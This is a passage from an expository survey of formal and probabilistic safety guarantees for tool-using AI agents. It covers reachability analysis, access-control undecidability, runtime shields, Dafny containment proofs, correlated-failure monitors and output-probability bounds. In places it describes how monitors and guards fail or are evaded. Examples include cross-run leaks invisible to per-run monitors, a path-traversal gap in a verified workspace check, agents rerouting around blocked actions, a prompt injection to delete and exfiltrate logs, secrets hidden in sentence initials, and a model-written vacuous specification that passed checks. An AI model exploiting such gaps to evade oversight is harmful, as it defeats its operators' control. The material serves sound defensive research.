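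Reachability analysis avoids this problem because the state includes the relevant history. A run-time guard can also track that history. Pandey and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible on its own but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. Without a guard, the model exceeded the agreed limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every such failure and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often checking actions one at a time fails depends on the agent.

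Blocking individual actions can also lead an agent to take another unsafe route. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which guards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has yet replicated the experiment.

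Some policies are harder still, because no single run can violate them. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and it proposes slot 11. Each proposal is allowed on its own, but someone who knows the pattern can infer the interview. The policy therefore requires any two runs t and t′ with the same instructions and the same free/busy view to disclose the same thing.

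Any run satisfies this condition when compared with itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag a run, so it detects no violations. This is Pandey and colleagues' separation result, and it holds however intelligent the monitor is. It follows almost directly from the definition. A monitor that tolerates false alarms can still catch violations, for example by blocking every message after the assistant has read the calendar. The result matters in practice because none of the six published guard designs they surveyed compares runs.

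They also showed the two scheduling runs to nine language models acting as judges. When judging one action at a time, eight models never objected in 30 repetitions, and the ninth objected in 3, compared with 1 for a harmless control. When the judges saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times. The scenarios were synthetic, and the result does not measure how often agents leak in this way. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in this way in any of 80 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 3.7 per cent on its rate for that task.

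An analyst can still check such policies with the fixed-point method by running two copies of the environment side by side. A state of the combined system is a pair of states, and it is dangerous if the two copies have the same permitted inputs but different disclosures. This squares the number of states, so a model with a thousand states has a million pairs.

### The limit from access control

The fixed-point computation is certain to stop only because the file model has a fixed, finite list of facts. Real systems let users create new files, programs and accounts without a set limit. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this case by describing a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present,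 then adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

The question may be easy to answer for a particular system. Tripunitara and Li give an example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, but nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants "read" requires the giver to have it already, so "nobody can read" is an invariant, even though Alice can create files without limit.

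Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of permissions. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time while the machine passes from one internal state to another. The construction goes as follows:

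1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the head has an additional right that names the machine's current internal state.
3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and replaces them. If the head moves past the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

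The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. Because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will reach its final state, none can decide whether an arbitrary system will leak that right. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors elsewhere in the paper, but the undecidability result stands. They extended this result to the question of whether a particular user can ever gain a particular right to a particular file.

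The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, as the Alice example shows. It also doesn't rule out finding leaks by search, since a program that tries every command sequence in order of length will eventually find a leak if there is one. If there is none, the program may run forever, and an observer can't tell whether the system is safe or the program just hasn't found a leak yet.

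Jones, Lipton and Snyder published a more encouraging result in the same year. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) observes that protection rules which look simple individually may interact in extremely complex ways. The take-grant model, which grew out of this work, keeps the interactions manageable by fixing the rules in advance. It represents a system as a graph, with subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows. Its four rules allow a subject to take a right from a point over which it has a "take" arrow, grant one of its own rights to a point over which it has a "grant" arrow, create a new point, or remove a right that it holds.

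Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* gives the exact condition under which x can gain a right over y. Either x already has the right, or another point has it and suitable paths of take and grant arrows connect that point to x. Subjects joined directly by such arrows form an "island" and can share every right that any of them holds. Certain longer paths, called bridges, carry rights between islands. Cooperating subjects can also pass rights backwards along an arrow. Creating new points never connects parts of the graph that had no such path at the start, so an algorithm needs to search only the initial graph, even though the graph can grow without limit. The search time grows in proportion to the size of the initial graph.

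Suppose a file agent can take rights from a backup program that is able to read the confidential file. The test finds this path immediately. If the agent has no such path to anyone with the right to read the file, it can never gain that right, however many helper programs it creates. But the backup program might copy the file into a log that the agent can read, which would give the agent the text without the right to the file. Bishop adds a second set of rules to trace such flows of information, and the file example requires them.

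Drawing on Harrison and colleagues' results and on later work that Bishop reviews, one can see what each restriction gains:

| Restriction on the model | Can an algorithm decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted; at most two conditions per command | No |
| Nothing is ever deleted; one condition per command | Yes |
| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes, though probably slowly if the commands vary |
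| Nothing new is ever created | Yes, but probably in exponential time |
| Take-grant's four fixed rules | Yes, in linear time |

Guaranteeing an answer therefore requires a less expressive model, and an unexpectedly small change, such as allowing one more condition per command, can remove the guarantee.

The same obstacle applies to agents that write and run code. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider an agent that runs a program p and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether p will finish, which no algorithm can do in general. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable but still intractable.

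Reachability analysis is possible without accepting everything the title of Franco and Gershenson's paper claims. They count an agent as unsafe if it runs any program that behaves like a known dangerous one, regardless of what that program can affect. An analyst of the file environment doesn't have to predict which program the agent will run, and can instead assume the worst possible one and work out which tool calls any program could make. This is an over-approximation, so it may classify an agent as unsafe when it would never have done harm, but the analysis will finish.

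### State explosion

Even a finite model may be too large to explore. A model with n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ conceivable states, and each additional fact doubles the number, a growth called state explosion. A computer that examines a billion states per second would take 13 days to examine 2⁵⁰ states and about 37 years to examine 2⁶⁰.

The number of reachable states also grows exponentially with the number of copies. Ten independent copies of the file environment without Publish have 5¹⁰ reachable combinations, or nearly ten million. If the copies really are independent, the analyst only needs to check the five states of one copy. If they share a folder, the analyst has to consider them together, because one agent may be able to publish a text that another has copied. Franco and Gershenson prove that agents that are safe separately may be unsafe in a group.

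Harrison and colleagues had already shown that the safety question is PSPACE-complete even when no command can create anything and the system therefore stays finite. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The time required is probably exponential in the worst case. Analysts try to avoid the worst case by using invariants, which need one check per action instead of one per state, formulas that describe many states at once, or cruder models with fewer facts. Published models of agents are still small, and the one that Zhu and Wang explored exhaustively has 340 states.

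### The highest probability of reaching the dangerous state

The analysis so far treats a state as either reachable or not, so a route that needs extraordinary luck counts the same as a certain one. A Markov decision process still leaves the choice of actions free but assigns probabilities to their results, with P(s′ | s, a) as the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this to agents that call tools.

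Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability, over all possible ways of choosing actions, of reaching the dangerous state from s within k steps. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 in a dangerous state and 0 elsewhere. For every other number of steps, Vₖ stays at 1 in a dangerous state, and elsewhere

Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The maximum plays the role of the havoc model, because at each step it picks the action that is worst for safety. Baheri and Wei show that an AI which remembers the whole history or acts at random cannot exceed this value.

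In the file example, suppose a person reviews requests for write access and grants each with probability 0.1. Once the agent has read the file and gained access, it needs two more steps, so V₂ = 1. If it has only read the file, it must first request access, so V₃ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. Reading the file takes one more step, so V₄ = 0.1 from the start. With a fifth step, the agent can ask a second time, which raises the value to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. In general, the value for T steps is 1 − 0.9^(T−3).

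| Steps allowed | Agent may ask again | First refusal ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 10% |
| 30 | 94% | 10% |

Plain reachability analysis finds the same four-step leak in both designs. However, a leak has a 10 per cent chance of occurring if the run ends after a refusal, and is nearly certain if requests are unlimited.

The recursion also handles the guessed 128-bit key, which necessarily counts as a danger in a plain havoc model. If the model instead treats each guess as a chance event with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a million guesses succeed with probability at most 3 in 10³³. Testing could not establish a bound that low, but the bound holds only if the key is random and nobody has leaked it.

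For most tools, nobody knows the probabilities in advance. Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and then assume the worst values that the data leave plausible. For n recorded uses of an action in a given state, they move up to

½ √((2/n) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ))

of the probability towards the most dangerous results, where m is the number of possible results, R is the number of state-and-action pairs to estimate, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 requests from before the agent read the file and 1,000 from after, with 100 granted in each group. With m = 2, R = 2 and 95 per cent confidence, the approval rate rises from 10 to 14.7 per cent, and the ten-step risk from 52 to 67 per cent.

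This bound requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action. If a human reviewer grows suspicious after several refusals, the analyst has to add the number of refusals to the state. The transition probabilities must also be the same for every agent. That is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whichever agent sends the command. It may not hold for a human reviewer, because a persuasive agent might win approval more often than the agents in the logs did.

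## Proofs that let the AI choose any action

A proof about an agent's environment needs something to stand in for the AI. The havoc model stands in for it by allowing any action that the interface accepts. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) implements this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, by declaring the AI as a method with no body. The declaration specifies only that the method returns an action, so Dafny accepts a proof only if it works for every possible action.

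A proof that lets the AI choose any action doesn't depend on the size of the elicitation gap. It still holds if the developer switches to a more capable model or someone fine-tunes the current one, as long as the software around the model stays the same. Moon and Varshney compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

The guarantee covers only what the agent does through the interface. It doesn't cover whether the agent's answers are truthful or manipulative, because that depends on what the text means.

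### Matching the software to a safe model

Moon and Varshney's proofs are about the containment layer, the software that receives the AI's requests and carries them out. At each step the AI supplies a typed action a, which takes one of a fixed list of forms, such as "read this path" or "call this tool". The layer moves from state s to state s′ and produces a boundary event e, which is either an effect on the outside world or a record that nothing happened. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. A refused action produces a no-effect event, so the policy constrains what the layer does as well as what it writes in its log.

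In the file example, suppose the shared folder also holds an ordinary report that the agent is supposed to publish. The company keeps all four tools and adds a layer that refuses Publish whenever F is true, that is, whenever the folder holds the confidential text. The policy is that no publish event occurs while F is true. This is easy to prove for the abstract model, but the real program has a list of files instead of a fact called F, so someone also has to show that the program behaves as the model does.

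A refinement proof does this. It uses a relation between the program's states and the model's states, and another between their boundary events, and it has to establish three conditions:

- **R1:** The program and the model start in matching states.
- **R2:** If they are in matching states and the program takes a step on action a, the model can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
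- **R3:** If the model's step satisfies the policy, so does the program's.

R2 catches most programming mistakes. Suppose the program looks for the confidential file by name before publishing, and the agent can rename the copy. Once the folder holds the renamed copy, the program would publish it. The model does not allow publishing when F is true, so it has no matching step and the proof fails.

The soundness theorem is that if the model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and the program refines the model, then the program satisfies its policy whatever AI is connected to it. The proof starts with any run of the program. R1 gives a matching starting state, and applying R2 at each step builds a run of the model with the same actions. The model satisfies its policy on this run because it does so for every sequence of actions, and R3 then implies that the program satisfies its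 policy too. The proof uses only the AI's sequence of actions, so it holds however the AI chose them.

### What Dafny proved about PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an open-source agent framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow runs an agent as a graph of steps, and they verified the loop that moves the agent from one step to the next, for an interface with four kinds of action. Dafny proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and never exceeds a maximum number of steps. To their knowledge, nobody had verified an agent framework in this way before. The proof covers a version of the loop written in Dafny, which Dafny compiles into Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted ones.

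These properties are modest, and they still need careful reading. In the lemma that Dafny checked, a file is inside the workspace if its path starts with the workspace's path. The path "/workspace/../secrets.txt" passes that test, but on most systems it leads outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent could read that file without violating anything that Dafny proved.

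Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny rejects faulty proofs, but it can't check whether a specification is the right one. A model that sees the code might write a specification that just describes what the code does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also required each specification to be valid Dafny, and required verification to fail both when they emptied the proof and when they planted an error in it. In four runs on two agents, every specification passed these checks and Dafny completed every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph.

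One of these successes was vacuous. The second agent kept a list of documents it had read, but the template for the safety property had no place for such a list. When the researchers let the model see the code, it left the template's list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls to check, and nothing constrained which documents the agent read. All three checks still passed. Without access to the code, the model had recorded document reads as tool calls, so it proved a useful property but mislabeled it. The researchers suggest also checking that each list in a policy can contain something.

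### What remains trusted

The theorem covers only modelled events. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. An agent that can also open a network connection without going through the interface violates this assumption. They recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if something bypasses the layer.

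A developer who relies on the proof still has to trust:

- the policy, which may not capture what the developer wanted;
- the relations that match the program's states and events to the model's;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that turns the model's text into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The proof makes no assumptions about the AI, its training or its prompts. Moon and Varshney argue that the assumptions it does make concern ordinary software and therefore do not weaken as AI improves. That is true, but if one of them is false, a more capable AI is more likely to discover and exploit the flaw.

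The guarantee is also stronger when the interface is narrower. If the agent is allowed to run any shell command, it can do whatever the shell can do, and the proof adds almost nothing. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to let agents write programs while keeping the guarantee. It treats the language model as an arbitrary function that returns a program in a restricted, typed language. That program may itself call agents, up to a fixed depth. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that behaves the same way, so a safety property that the language guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents.

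### Events that the layer cannot refuse

Tool results, human decisions and accidents also change the environment, and a containment layer can't refuse them. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, prove safety for every combined sequence of agent requests and outside events. Their equivalent of the containment layer, a supervisor, has to refuse any action that later events could turn into a violation. In their example, an agent releases new software, and an incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started. If the rollout then finishes without another request, the release goes live during the freeze. They found that safe deployment requires a rollout with a later step that the supervisor can still refuse.

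Gu and Zhu also model approvals as marks that an action uses up. If there are no approvals at the start, the number of unspent ones is

approvals given − actions carried out.

This number can't fall below zero, so actions can never outnumber approvals. A simple "approved" flag doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can use the same flag twice.

Their result needs assumptions much like those behind the PocketFlow proof, and they give an example of how each can fail. In one example, the interface mistakes a request to delete the production database for a request to delete the test database. They consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. The supervisor also doesn't evaluate the content of permitted requests, so a secret hidden in the text of an allowed message would get through unless another check caught it.

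### A risk bound for every controller

The containment proof shows that certain events never happen. Baheri and Wei allow some risk and certify an upper limit on it. Their filter, which they call a shield, specifies a set D(s) of permitted actions for each state s. Engineers choose a few true-or-false facts about the environment to define the states, and they list every possible result of each action. Let C(s, a) be the confidence set, which contains the probabilities of these results that the logs leave plausible. The earlier recursion then gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the dangerous state within k steps:

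V̄ₖ(s) = max over a in D(s), and over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

Baheri and Wei prove that, with confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the bound holds for every controller that obeys the filter. A controller is whatever chooses the actions, such as a language model. The company can therefore replace one model with another without recalculating anything, as long as the environment, the interface and the definition of harm stay the same.

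In the file example with a human reviewer, the worst plausible approval rate was 14.7 per cent. If the filter allows only one request per run, the certified risk of a leak is 14.7 per cent, however many steps the run has. If the company accepts at most 5 per cent, the filter has to forbid another action, such as Copy. Forbidding everything except stopping would always meet the limit, but it would make the agent useless. Baheri and Wei remove one action at a time, preferring removals that reduce the risk a lot and interfere little with the task.

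The agent's choices affect which actions appear in the logs and how often. The number of observations of an action may therefore be correlated with their results, which would invalidate a standard confidence interval. Baheri and Wei avoid this by choosing the number of observations for each action in advance and discarding any extra ones. If an action has too few observations, they treat every possible assignment of probabilities to the listed results as plausible.

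The certificate needs the two conditions already described: what happens next depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property), and the environment treats every agent alike. It also rests on three further assumptions:

- **Irreversibility:** Once the environment enters a dangerous state, it stays there.
- **A safe stop:** From any state that is not yet dangerous, the agent can hand control to a person and end the run safely.

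- **Known outcomes:** The engineers' list of possible results leaves nothing out.

The safe stop may be hard to arrange. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database, for example, might leave it unusable.

If the Markov property holds only approximately, the certificate has to include a penalty. Let η be the largest total change that history can make to the probabilities of an action's results. Over T steps, the bound rises by at most T·η/2. Suppose a reviewer approves 10 per cent of requests after one history and 14 per cent after another. The probabilities of approval and refusal each change by 0.04, so η is 0.08. Over ten steps the penalty could be as high as 0.4, raising a certified risk from 5 per cent to 45 per cent. To keep the penalty to one percentage point, η would have to be at most 0.002. The certificate is therefore much more useful for predictable software than for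 people whose decisions depend on earlier events.

### Tests of the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. Without a filter, the worst possible controller reached the dangerous cells almost every time. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk limit of 10 per cent, their method certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst case was 0.9 per cent. The filter forbade 50.5 per cent of the available combinations of state and action, but would have needed to forbid only 25.5 per cent if it could have used the discarded observations. They repeated the test with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

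A second environment was closer to real use. An agent had to change a file in a production system after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then changing or deleting files, or by deleting data elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that did neither, so they contained no example of either hazard. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and tested each against a controller that tried to cause harm:

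| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by the hostile controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Assumes the worst plausible probabilities | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

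A competent agent completed its task 99 per cent of the time with every filter. The filter that treated the estimates as exact failed because it gave unseen hazards a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's filter, in the last row, treated unobserved actions as maximally uncertain and blocked those that could lead to harm. This worked because harm was on the engineers' list of possible results. If the hazard had been missing from both the list and the logs, the certificate would have been wrong.

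They then put seven controllers behind the same filter: a scripted agent and three small Qwen2.5 language models, with each model run at two levels of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which had a hidden instruction in the first file to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in between 0 and 84.7 per cent of episodes. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which gives an upper limit of 0.29 per cent on the average rate. Since the certified risk was already zero, the episodes mainly tested the software and the assumptions. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how a highly capable attacker might get around the filter.

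Baheri and Wei also tested whether earlier states helped predict what happened next, which would contradict the Markov property. They found no evidence of this in either environment. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases it could examine. They warn that the test can reveal an inadequate set of facts but cannot prove that a set is adequate.

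### Components that may fail together

Some policies depend on facts that software can't determine reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide. If an agent uses several such checks, the overall risk depends on whether they fail at the same time.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on this risk without assuming that errors are independent. Each time an agent proposes an action, their monitor traces the paths that sensitive data could have taken through the run so far, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, combines the result with file B, and prepares to send the combined data to an outside company. File A is sensitive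 with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

If all these events are independent, the redacted version of A is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file is sensitive with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the first probability to 0.1. If those failures also never coincide with B being sensitive, the combined file is sensitive with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. No other relationship between the events gives a higher probability, so 0.3 is the upper bound. A company that blocks messages with a risk of 30 per cent or more would send this one if it assumed independence and block it if it used the bound.

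The error can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice, assuming independence lowers the calculated failure probability from p to p². But if the tool misses the same name both times, the probability is still p. Butler and Finelli objected to the same assumption when engineers applied it to several versions of an aircraft program.

An exact calculation runs into state explosion because it has to consider every combination of true and false facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. Every real set of probabilities satisfies the looser constraints on these values, so the approximate bound can be higher than the exact one but never lower.

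They tested it on 574 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, leaving out any whose calculation was too large to check exactly. An action counted as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a chosen limit. At all three limits tested, their monitor blocked every unsafe action and no safe ones on the benchmark of command-line tasks. A method that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 per cent of the unsafe actions. The new calculation averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The probabilities were randomly generated, so the test measures the accuracy of the calculation and not how often real agents leak data.

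Assuming independence can also make the estimated risk too high. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the monitors the information that all the input files tended to be sensitive together, the true worst-case risk fell. In this case, at the strictest limit, only 61 per cent of the actions the independence method blocked were unsafe, compared with 98 per cent of those their own method blocked.

The bound becomes less useful on long runs. Suppose an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2 per cent chance of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 2 per cent if either all of them are or none are, about 64 per cent if they are independent, and 100 per cent if exactly one is always sensitive. Without information about how the files are related, a monitor has to use 100 per cent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't change the tools' failure rates.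 An attacker could break that assumption by learning to write personal information in a form that the detector misses.

### The price in useful work

A safe layer can leave an agent unable to finish its task. In the file example, the layer refuses Publish once the folder holds the confidential text, and no tool can remove the text, so after one mistaken Copy the agent can never publish the ordinary report. A stricter layer that refused Copy would have kept the task possible. Gu and Zhu therefore require that a run can always be finished, and they calculate the supervisor that refuses the least while meeting this requirement. Even that supervisor may be a poor choice, because an agent can keep making requests that the supervisor will refuse, and each new attempt requires another call to the language model. They prove that it can lead to arbitrarily more of these calls than a stricter supervisor.

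Letting the agent recover from a refusal helps. In Baheri and Wei's production environment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 3.3 per cent of its tasks without the filter and 38.7 per cent with it. The model tended to request access before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the request and prompted the model again, it went back and got the confirmation, which it could not have done if the filter had ended the run at the first refusal.

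He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, give the agent more help by having it write a plan, which Dafny checks before the agent uses any tools. A monitor then blocks any call that would break a rule, and the plan shows the agent what else it could do. They tested four models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations with this system. That was to be expected, since the monitor enforces the same rules that determine the score. How much work the agents completed is more informative. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

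| Tasks | Completed without safeguards | Completed without safeguards or violations | Completed with SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and command line | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With the safeguards, the model completed more work on the airline and retail tasks but less on the file and command-line tasks, although more of its work there followed the rules. Part of the gain on the airline tasks came from planning itself. For GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan raised the share of tasks completed without violations from 34 to 44 per cent. The full system reached 60 per cent, at about four times the cost per task of running without safeguards. People also had to check and correct the formal rules, which took a few hours for each set of tasks.

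Restrictions rule out much more useful work when the interface can't distinguish useful actions from harmful ones. Suppose the company gives the file agent a tool for writing text, and asks it to read the confidential file and publish a summary without the secrets. Under the havoc model, the agent might type out the whole file, or encode it in the first letter of each sentence. The company can therefore prove that the text stays confidential only if the agent is barred from publishing anything it writes after reading the file. A human employee could write a safe summary, and perhaps the agent could too, but the proof can't rely on the agent's judgement. The company could have someone check each summary, but the system's safety would then depend on how reliable that check is.

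For the same reason, the bound is uninformative wherever a skilled person with the agent's access could reach the dangerous state. An engineer who can deploy software and change its security settings can usually take the service down. If an agent has the same permissions, its worst-case probability of doing so is 100 per cent, and better logs or a more precise model of the environment won't reduce it. In Baheri and Wei's production environment, the worst-case risk without a filter was 100 per cent for every agent, although the scripted agent caused no harm in 150 episodes and one of the language models caused harm in more than four out of five episodes.

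## What can be proved about the model itself

A proof about an environment cannot rule out harm that happens somewhere the developer does not control. For example, a model might explain how to make a weapon or persuade someone to hand over a password, or a thief might run it on the open internet. Ruling out such harms would require a bound on the model itself. Several kinds of formal results about language models now exist, but none comes close to such a bound.

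### Checking a model's choices state by state

The havoc model lets the AI choose any action. A proof about one particular model can instead use the actions it actually chooses, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do for three small games. In each state s of a game, a program I writes a prompt that describes the state, the language model f answers, and a parser O turns the answer into an action. The model's policy is therefore

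π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The tool computes the reachable states, following only the action the model chose in each state. No choices remain, so the result is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of ever reaching a bad state. Storm works on the whole chain rather than simulating runs, so the answer is exact apart from a small numerical error.

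These are the probabilities for five small models and for a conventional game-playing network:

| Model | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conventional network | 0% | 18% | 0% |

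Mistral's perfect score on the ice is less impressive than it looks, because the model never reaches the goal. The goal is at least six moves from the start, and the model's chain has only four states. The results are consistent with a player that always tries to move up from the top row and so moves only when it slips sideways.

The method is exact because of three restrictions. First, Gross and colleagues fix the random seed, so the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Second, the prompt contains only the current state, so one query is enough to determine what the model does in that state. If the prompt also contained the history of the game, each history would need its own query, and ten moves with three possible results each can produce 59,049 histories. Third, the games are small enough to query every reachable state. The largest chain had 691 states and took about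 11 minutes.

The tool verifies the model together with its prompt and parser. Rewording the instructions changes the model's input in every state and may change every action, so the calculation must be redone. Each result applies to only one member of E, the set of all ways of running the agent, but a claim that the agent is unable to do something must hold for all of them.

Exact checking can still find failures that an accuracy score misses. In Gross (2026), *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, a language model writes the weights of small game-playing networks, and the model checker Storm checks them. In one run, edits raised a network's agreement with the known best actions to 98.4 per cent but made it violate its safety requirement.

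### Learning a model of the agent from its behaviour

When there are too many states to query, an analyst can learn a Markov chain from records of the agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for a household robot, describing each state by a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In one example, the records contain 184 steps from the state where the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen. The stove goes on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that change is about 17 per cent. ProbGuard uses the learned chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes when it falls too low.

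Its guarantee concerns the error in this prediction. If P is the true probability of staying safe and P̂ is the probability in the learned chain, then with enough records

|P̂ − P| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the strongest version of the guarantee requires between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs in the household tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task, so their experiments show how the monitor performs without that guarantee. When the monitor warned the agent to reconsider, the share of unsafe runs fell from 41 to 14 per cent, and task completion fell from 59 to 48 per cent.

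Even with 100,000 runs, P would describe only what this agent does on tasks like the recorded ones. A hostile prompt or fine-tuning could give the agent a different chain that the records do not describe. The guarantee also does not cover errors caused by omitting something important from the chosen facts.

Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids the problem of a changed agent, because it uses logs only to estimate how the environment responds.

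### Bounds on the probability of an output

A language model that samples at random gives nearly every possible text some probability, however small, so a proof can rarely rule out a dangerous output. Useful proofs instead have to bound the probability of such an output. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates these bounds for one prompt at a time. The method needs the model's probabilities for each next token and an oracle, a program that labels any complete response as acceptable or not.

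BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. At any point, the probabilities of finished acceptable responses, finished violations and unresolved responses add up to 1. The probability of an acceptable response is therefore at least the total for finished acceptable responses and at most 1 minus the total for finished violations.

Suppose someone asks a model for a password. The model begins with "No" with probability 0.7 and then stops with probability 0.9, which gives 0.63 for an acceptable response. It begins with "The" with probability 0.2 and goes on to reveal the password with probability 0.6, which gives 0.12 for a violation. The remaining 0.25 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.63 and 0.88. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the upper bound of 0.88 proves that the prompt is risky.

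Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they combined requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations and sampled 300 of the combinations. On the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 of the 300 prompts risky for Llama 3.3 70B and one safe, and could not classify the other 20. A method that sampled whole responses and added up their probabilities proved only 34 risky. For Qwen3 4B, BEAVER proved 142 prompts safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

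BEAVER computes sound bounds on large language models, which many researchers thought infeasible. But "safe" here means only that the probability of a violation is at most 10 per cent. To prove that it is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. For Llama on the toxicity task, it left an average of 21.5 per cent unresolved.

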